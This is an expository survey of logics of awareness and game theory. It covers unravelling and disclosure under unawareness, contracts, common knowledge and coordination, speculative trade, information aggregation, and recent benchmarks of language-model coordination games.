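Game theorists usually prove the unravelling result using an equilibrium, in which each player already correctly anticipates how the others will play. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) argue in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* that this assumption makes little sense when awareness changes during play. A player who has only just become aware of an option can't have learned from experience how others use it.

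They use prudent rationalizability instead, which removes strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round only if it is a best response to some belief about the others' strategies. That belief must give positive probability to every one of their strategies that has survived so far and is compatible with what the player has seen. With full awareness, these rounds correspond closely to the rows of the restaurant table and lead to complete unravelling. Unravelling can fail if the buyer may be unaware of some dimension of quality.

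In their approach, a player who becomes aware of an action through another player also looks for the best explanation of why that player mentioned it, as a listener might when Franke and de Jager's baker suggests shortbread. The prudence requirement matters for the speaker as well. A restaurateur shouldn't mention a rival across the street just because he is certain that the patron won't go there, because mentioning it is a bad idea once he gives even a small probability to her going.

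Competition can help an unaware listener, because a rival may want to mention what the speaker leaves out. Heifetz and colleagues describe work by Schipper and Woo on election campaigns, where voters are unaware of some political issues and candidates choose which issues to raise with which voters. Competition, negative campaigning and targeted messages all affect how much information the candidates reveal.

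A well-informed party does not always tell listeners about possibilities they have overlooked. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a buyer who is about to offer a contract to a supplier. She doesn't know his costs and has never considered some of the possible cost levels, which he can tell her about before she makes her offer. If she has two cost levels in mind and has overlooked a higher one, telling her can be profitable for him because it makes the original two look better. With more cost levels, telling her may no longer be profitable. If she has overlooked only lower costs, the supplier doesn't tell her, whatever his own costs, and she never finds out that the work could be done more cheaply.

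Francetich and Schipper use reverse Bayesianism to model how the new cost levels affect the listener's beliefs, but they also let her learn from the supplier's decision to mention them. This answers part of Halpern and Piermont's objection. A modeller can assume that becoming aware of a new possibility doesn't itself change the odds between familiar ones, and still let the listener revise those odds because of who mentioned it and why.

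Sellers can profit from unawareness in auctions too. Li and Schipper (2024) model bidders whose value for an object is a sum of separate random amounts, one for each characteristic, and who leave out any characteristic they are unaware of. The seller decides which characteristics to mention before the auction. By charging the right entry fee, the seller can capture an extra "unawareness rent". (Whether two parties would trade at all purely because each has overlooked something is a separate question, about agreement.)

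### Contracts between partly aware parties

A buyer who doubts a seller's word would normally ask for a contract. If she wants a computer only when it has some property Q, she can agree to pay only if it has Q, and the seller's silence no longer matters. But she can't write this contract if she is unaware of Q.

Halpern and Piermont's logic of partial awareness gives her a way around this. In this logic, an agent may be aware of a concept, which is a combination of properties, without being aware of all the properties that define it. For example, someone who has read a magazine article about quantum computers knows that something distinguishes them from ordinary ones but may never have heard of qubits.

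In their example, neither the buyer nor the seller is aware of Q, but both are aware of another property, P, and of the concept of a quantum computer. The buyer considers three worlds possible. In the first two, a quantum computer is by definition one with both P and Q. In the third, it is defined differently:

| World | Has P | Has Q | Is a quantum computer | She wants it | Has P and is a quantum computer |
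|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | no |

In world 3, a contract to buy the machine if it is a quantum computer would make her buy a machine she doesn't want. If she agrees to buy it only if it has P and is a quantum computer, the last column matches what she wants in every world. This contract gives her the same result as one that mentions Q.

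Halpern and Piermont prove that this works quite generally. Suppose that both parties are aware of the same things and consider finitely many worlds possible, and that what they want depends only on properties and concepts they are aware of. Then there is a contract that both can express and accept, and that leaves no further gains from trade. If what they want depends only on those properties, the contract doesn't need to mention concepts.

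Requiring both parties to be aware of the same things is reasonable once they have read the contract, but much less so while they are writing it. As Halpern and Piermont note, one party may prefer to leave out a clause rather than alert the other to the issue. The method also works only if some concept happens to cover the missing property. A buyer who had never heard of quantum computers would have nothing to put in that property's place.

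### What a duty to disclose would require

For such cases, Halpern and Piermont suggest that a legal system can help by punishing strategic concealment of information, which gives unaware buyers some recourse. Models of consumer markets mostly support intervention. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that mandatory disclosure makes unaware consumers better off, as long as it doesn't change whether the firm enters the market. But the firm's expected profit falls as more consumers are aware from the start, so a duty to inform them could keep some firms out. In an earlier model, presented in *Worried about Adverse Product Effects?* (2010), they find that total surplus may even be larger when consumers are unaware of a possible adverse effect.

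A duty to answer questions truthfully doesn't help a patron who has never heard of grades, since she can't ask what grade the restaurant got. She can ask "Is there anything else I should know?", but only if she suspects that there is. To help her, the duty has to require disclosure before anyone asks.

A disclosure policy also has to specify how much the speaker must explain. Li and colleagues distinguish between policies that enhance awareness and policies of full disclosure. If patrons were good strategic reasoners, telling them that restaurants have grades from A to F would be enough, because unravelling would lead restaurants to disclose their grades. But in the experiments, many receivers aren't suspicious enough of silence even when they know what the sender could have disclosed, so requiring the restaurant to post its grade is safer. A B on its own can still mislead a patron who doesn't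 know the scale, so the notice should also say that B is the second best of five grades.

The duty to disclose shouldn't depend on the speaker knowing that the listener is unaware. The shop owner who has heard of the cheap supply route wrongly assumes that her competitor has heard of it too. If the duty required that knowledge, a seller who made the same mistake about a customer would be exempt, and a dishonest seller could claim to have made it. Speakers should instead have to disclose anything they explicitly know that would probably change the listener's decision, unless they have good evidence that the listener already knows it.

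A speaker could comply with a duty to disclose by handing over eighty pages of conditions. The listener may attend to none of them, or meet so many new terms that she can't use any. Because a signature shows only that she received the document, the speaker should have to check that she understands it when the stakes are high, for instance by asking her to explain the main risk in her own words.

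## Agreement and coordination between agents with different awareness

A buyer who can explain the main risk in her own words has understood the seller. For the two to act together, the seller may also need to know that she has understood, and she may need to know that he knows. If every further level matters too, they need common knowledge, which Ann and Bob could get from a phone call but not from emails. In a Kripke model, a fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true at every world reachable from the actual world by following the members' arrows, in any order and for any number of steps.

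Joint action can depend on this. Suppose Ann and Bob have to lift a heavy sluice gate. Anyone who lifts alone gets hurt, so each of them lifts only if certain that the other will too. Then:

1. At any world where both lift, both know that both are lifting.
2. So both are lifting at every world that either of them considers possible.
3. The same is true of the worlds they would consider possible from there, and so on.
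4. So if both lift, it is common knowledge that both are lifting.

So if any chain of arrows leads to a world where one of them doesn't lift, neither lifts now. Few real tasks are this strict. If Ann will accept a 5% risk of getting hurt, she will still lift when she thinks the chance that Bob won't is below 5%.

The agents may also need common knowledge of how each of them decides. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves this for two agents who have to agree on a number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and this is common knowledge. Agent a then outputs either the smaller number or the larger. If it isn't common knowledge which rule she follows, her output isn't common knowledge either.

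### A public message that nobody can act on

A supervisor announces p, "the penstock is clear", over a loudspeaker. This is the signal to lift. Ann knows what a penstock is. So does Bob, but he is new and Ann isn't sure that he knows the word. Two worlds represent her doubt. Both have p true, and Ann can't tell them apart:

| Formula | Reading | Bob knows the word (actual) | Bob doesn't know the word |
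|---|---|---|---|
| E_a p | Ann explicitly knows p | true | true |
| E_b p | Bob explicitly knows p | true | false |
| E_a E_b p | Ann explicitly knows that Bob explicitly knows p | false | false |

In a logic without awareness, the announcement would make p common knowledge. Here Ann and Bob both explicitly know p, but Ann doesn't know that Bob does. At the second world, Bob doesn't lift because he hasn't understood the announcement. Ann considers that world possible, so she doesn't lift. Bob then can't be certain that she will, so he doesn't lift either, and the gate stays down although both understood the announcement.

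Doubt about whether an agent was paying attention has the same effect. Suppose Ann is sure of Bob's vocabulary but thinks he may have been wearing ear protectors. In the logics of attention, she then considers it possible that he believes nobody announced anything.

The remedies are different, though. If the supervisor gets both of them to look up and then repeats the announcement, Ann no longer has to wonder whether Bob heard it. But repeating an unfamiliar word doesn't explain it, and Ann can infer from Bob's nod only that he was listening. He would do better to paraphrase the announcement, for example by saying "so nothing is blocking the pipe".

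Schipper shows that if a group has common certainty of an event, where certainty means belief with probability 1, then everyone in the group is aware of that event. So two agents with different vocabularies can be commonly certain only of what their shared atoms can express. Common awareness is much easier to achieve, because if everyone is aware of an event, everyone is also aware of everyone's awareness of it, at every level. But this only means that Ann can think about whether Bob is aware of p, which she can do whenever she is aware of p herself.

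### When differences in awareness lead to trade

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have the same prior probabilities, it can't be common knowledge that they now give an event different probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann now gives some event probability x and Bob gives it probability y. Take all the worlds reachable from the actual one by following their arrows. Ann's information divides this set into groups of worlds, and she gives the event probability x within every group, so the event's prior probability given the whole set is also x. The same reasoning with Bob's groups gives y. Since they share a prior, x = y.

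Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 is a similar result about prices. Suppose two people have the same prior and are commonly certain that both are willing to trade a share at some price. The seller's estimates of its value average no more than the price, and the buyer's average no less. Both averages are of the same quantity over the same worlds, so both equal the price and neither person expects to gain. People may still trade because one of them needs cash, but they won't trade purely because they have different information.

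Schipper asks whether this still holds under unawareness, using the earlier example of the firm's owner, who is aware only of a possible lawsuit, and the potential buyer, who is aware only of a possible innovation. A share is currently worth $100. The lawsuit would lower its value by $20 and the innovation would raise it by $20. Each has a probability of one half.

| Whose view | Aware of | Expected value of a share | Attitude to trading at $100 |
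|---|---|---|---|
| the owner | lawsuit | $90 | wants to sell |
| the buyer | innovation | $110 | wants to buy |
| the buyer, as the owner pictures her | neither | $100 | indifferent |
| the owner, as the buyer pictures him | neither | $100 | indifferent |
| someone who has thought of both | both | $100 | indifferent |

If the buyer offers $100, each of them expects to gain $10 a share and takes the other to be indifferent. It is therefore common certainty that both are willing to trade, and each strictly prefers to. Meier and Schipper point out that this is impossible in standard models with a common prior. The averaging argument fails here because the two average over different worlds. His worlds differ in whether there is a lawsuit, and hers in whether there is an innovation. As the last row shows, the gains they expect come entirely from what each has overlooked. If he told her about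 the possible lawsuit and she told him about the possible innovation, they would no longer have a reason to trade.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, prove that with a common prior, there can't be common certainty that both parties *strictly* prefer to trade. They also prove a version of Aumann's theorem for agents with unawareness. The example shows roughly why the first result holds. If we follow what each person believes about the other, we soon reach the empty vocabulary, where both value the share at $100. Common certainty of a strict preference would require both to expect a gain there too, which they can't because their beliefs there are identical.

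Schipper takes the theorem to show that models of unawareness still make testable predictions, which matters because one might suspect that unawareness can explain any behaviour. In standard models, agents must share a prior if no speculative trade is possible, but Heifetz and colleagues found a counterexample when agents may be unaware.

Schipper also concludes that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out speculation. If the buyer has to pay a tax of $1 a share, the owner can no longer explain her offer of $100 by supposing that she values the share at $100 and is indifferent about buying it, because it would cost her $101.

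This is too strong as a prediction of what people will do, because the theorem rules out common certainty, and people can trade without it. After paying the tax, the real buyer still expects to gain $9 a share, and any tax below $20 leaves some price at which both would want to trade. The owner could offer the shares at $95, confident that he would gain $5 and the buyer $4. His view becomes hard to maintain only at the next step, because the buyer he imagines would wonder why anybody was selling a $100 share for $95.

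Galanis's *Speculation under unawareness* (2018) similarly shows that unawareness can't generate speculation in settings that assume common knowledge, but can in settings that don't, such as speculation in equilibrium, unless the agents' awareness meets stronger conditions.

### Learning from a surprising announcement

An offer of $95 would surprise the real buyer too, because she believes the owner thinks the shares are worth $100. In *Updating Awareness and Information Aggregation*, Galanis and Kotronis (2021) model traders who learn from such surprises. The traders take turns announcing what they think a security is worth. In the version with a quadratic payoff, each trader earns the amount by which her announcement reduces the squared error of the previous one. Galanis and Kotronis assume that each trader considers only her current payoff, so she does best to announce her expected value.

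In a simple version of their example, a security pays 1 if a company merges and nothing otherwise. Three states are equally likely, and the merger happens only in state 1, the actual state. Trader 1 knows that it isn't state 2, and trader 2 knows that it isn't state 3. But trader 2 is unaware of the matter trader 1 has information about, so she believes that trader 1 knows nothing.

| Round | Speaker | Announcement | Reason |
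|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | market maker | 1/3 | no information |
| 1 | trader 1 | 1/2 | it is state 1 or state 3 |
| 2 | trader 2 | 1 | only state 1 fits both her own information and what she heard |
| 3 | trader 1 | 1 | trader 2 would announce 1 only in state 1 |

Trader 2 expected trader 1 to announce 1/3 in round 1. None of the states she can conceive of would lead trader 1 to announce 1/2. She might dismiss trader 1 as confused, in which case there is no reason to expect them ever to agree. In the model, she instead becomes aware of what she was missing, realises that trader 1 must have ruled out state 2, and works out that there will be a merger.

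Galanis and Kotronis prove that the traders eventually agree if two conditions hold. First, whenever a trader hears an announcement she had ruled out, she becomes aware of just enough to explain it. Second, she never rules out the truth, or as much of it as she can express. Any increase in her awareness then includes something the speaker was already aware of. Under a further mild condition, it includes nothing else. Agreement therefore requires the traders to understand each other, but not to think of anything new to the group.

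The traders may still agree on the wrong price. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each of two traders sees a different coin, and a security pays 1 if the coins match. Whatever a trader sees, the chance of a match is 1/2, so both announce 1/2 for ever, although together they have all the information. To exclude such cases, Galanis and Kotronis require the security to be "separable". Roughly, this means that as long as its value is in doubt, some trader may have information that changes her estimate. The security has to be separable once the traders have stopped learning, because one that was separable at the start may not be after a trader becomes more aware.

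The second condition is where more information can do harm. In a variant of the example, state 3 is the actual state and both traders know only that it isn't state 2. Without hearing trader 1, trader 2 would announce 1/2. She again expects trader 1 to announce 1/3 but hears 1/2. It doesn't occur to her that trader 1 could know anything about state 2, so she concludes that trader 1 has ruled out state 3. That leaves only state 1, so she announces 1 for a security that pays nothing. Her squared error is 1, whereas it would have been 1/4 if she had heard nothing. If trader 1 then accepts her announcement, they agree on 1.

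Trader 2 reasoned correctly from the announcement but was wrong about where it came from. The theorem's assumptions rule out such errors. Galanis and Kotronis reasonably defend their approach as much less demanding than assuming that everyone knows what information everyone else has. But a bare number like 1/2 gives a listener very little help in finding the concept she lacks, whereas in conversation she could ask for the reason behind it.

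The theorem also does not cover traders who think ahead. A trader who expects to speak again might announce a misleading price now and profit by correcting it later.

### Being aware that another agent is there

Ann and Bob knew of each other, as did the two traders, but an agent can't coordinate with another it isn't aware of. Some earlier logics let an agent discover or forget that another exists. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) treats awareness of another agent as a kind of knowledge and distinguishes two forms of it.

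In their example, Ann leaves a museum in Singapore and sees a parked car, which is an unmarked police vehicle. A text message tells her that the self-driving taxi she booked has arrived. The taxi is around the corner, where she can't see it. For all she knows, the car in front of her is the taxi:

| World | The car she can see | Around the corner |
|---|---|---|
| actual | police vehicle | taxi |
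| the other one she considers possible | taxi | nothing |

Ann is aware of the police vehicle *de re*, as a particular object, though she doesn't know that it belongs to the police. She is aware of the taxi *de dicto*, under a description, though she couldn't point to it. The definitions, for an agent a at a world w, are:

- a is de re aware of someone with property φ if some agent b has φ at w, and b is present at every world that a can't distinguish from w;
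- a is de dicto aware of someone with φ if every world that a can't distinguish from w contains some agent with φ, not necessarily the same one each time.

De dicto and de re awareness obey different laws. De dicto awareness is open to introspection, so if Ann has it, she knows that she has it. But she can be de re aware of something without knowing that she is. For example, she is de re aware of a police vehicle at the actual world but not at the other world, where there is no police vehicle, so she doesn't know that she is aware of one. If she is de re aware of someone who is a police officer or a taxi driver, then she is de re aware of a police officer or de re aware of a taxi driver. This fails for de dicto awareness, since a message might tell her only that one or the other has arrived.

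The paper's main result is a sound and complete axiom system for both forms together with an agent's knowledge about herself. Unlike an awareness set, these definitions don't restrict which concepts an agent has, and Ann does know what a police vehicle is.

Both forms matter for machines that respond to others. An autopilot that detects a person crossing the road must brake for that particular person, whatever else is true of her, so it needs de re awareness. If it detects a siren, it may have to make way for a police car before it can tell which vehicle behind it is the police car. De dicto awareness is then enough to determine that the rule applies, but not to send the police car a message. Naumov and Pavlova's robot examples show how easily one can confuse the two forms when writing an instruction. "Introduce yourself if a guard becomes aware of you" requires the guard to have noticed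 the robot as an object, whereas "Report any sighting of a series i17 robot" requires the guard to know what she is looking at.

This still falls far short of coordination. Two cars at a junction have to notice each other, and each has to know that the other has noticed it. The language can describe a car as aware of someone who is aware of a taxi, but it has no names for agents, so it can't specify which taxi unless some property singles it out. It also has no operator for common knowledge.

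### Tests on artificial agents

Much recent work applying epistemic logic to artificial agents assumes full awareness. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) describes agents who pass on secrets in calls. An agent in its model has a secret exactly when it knows that it has it, so the model can't represent an agent like the cook, who has information she isn't thinking about. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds time to ordinary epistemic logic because agents' beliefs about their environment change. But its agents still have implicit knowledge, which means they know whatever is true in all the scenarios they consider possible and are therefore logically omniscient.

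*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests whether pairs of language models can coordinate when they know different things. Each player gets a profession, and both see the same four words in random order. They have to pick the same word without communicating. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both more loosely, and one is a common word that fits neither. For a chef and a surgeon, the list might be "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "house".

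The researchers varied who knew the other's profession, and told both players exactly who knew what. They ran 14 models through 10 scenarios, each under three conditions and with three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. The best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | the word that fits both | nearly always succeeded | failed in more than half of games |
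| only player 1 | player 2's word | nearly always succeeded | succeeded in about 20–30% |
| neither | the word that fits neither | struggled unless told to think about the other player's knowledge | matched in about 10–30% with that instruction, and almost never without it |

When only player 1 knew both professions, the most common mistake was that she picked her own word or the shared one, as though player 2 knew both too. Similarly, the shop owner who had heard of the cheap supply route acted as though her competitor had also heard of it. Rocca and colleagues analyzed the models' written reasoning and traced most failures to errors in tracking who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as mutual.

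The scores depend on accepting the expected choices as the right ones. A player who doesn't know her partner's profession can often guess it from the list, since a chef who sees "scalpel" has a good clue. Two players who both reason this way might sensibly settle on "knife", but the researchers would count their agreement as accidental. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the written reasoning, including its own. Most of the models were fairly small, with downloadable weights, so the low scores are weak evidence about the strongest models.

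More importantly for awareness logic, a player in this game is uncertain about her partner's profession but not unaware of it, since she can think about the question and knows she lacks the answer. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test closer to the sluice gate case. Several language-model agents must talk to each other to coordinate over keys and doors, so that researchers can study how something close to common knowledge might emerge. This test also concerns shared knowledge rather than missing concepts.

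There seems to be no test yet of what awareness logic itself predicts about coordination between artificial agents. One difficulty is that nearly every ordinary concept appears in language models' training data. An experimenter could avoid this by inventing a term and defining it in only one agent's instructions. Both agents would then receive a public message that uses the term, and would score only if they acted on it together. The logic predicts that the agent with the definition should explain the term before acting, unless it has good reason to think its partner already understands it. A second version could give both agents the definition without telling either that the other has it, as with Ann and Bob at the gate.
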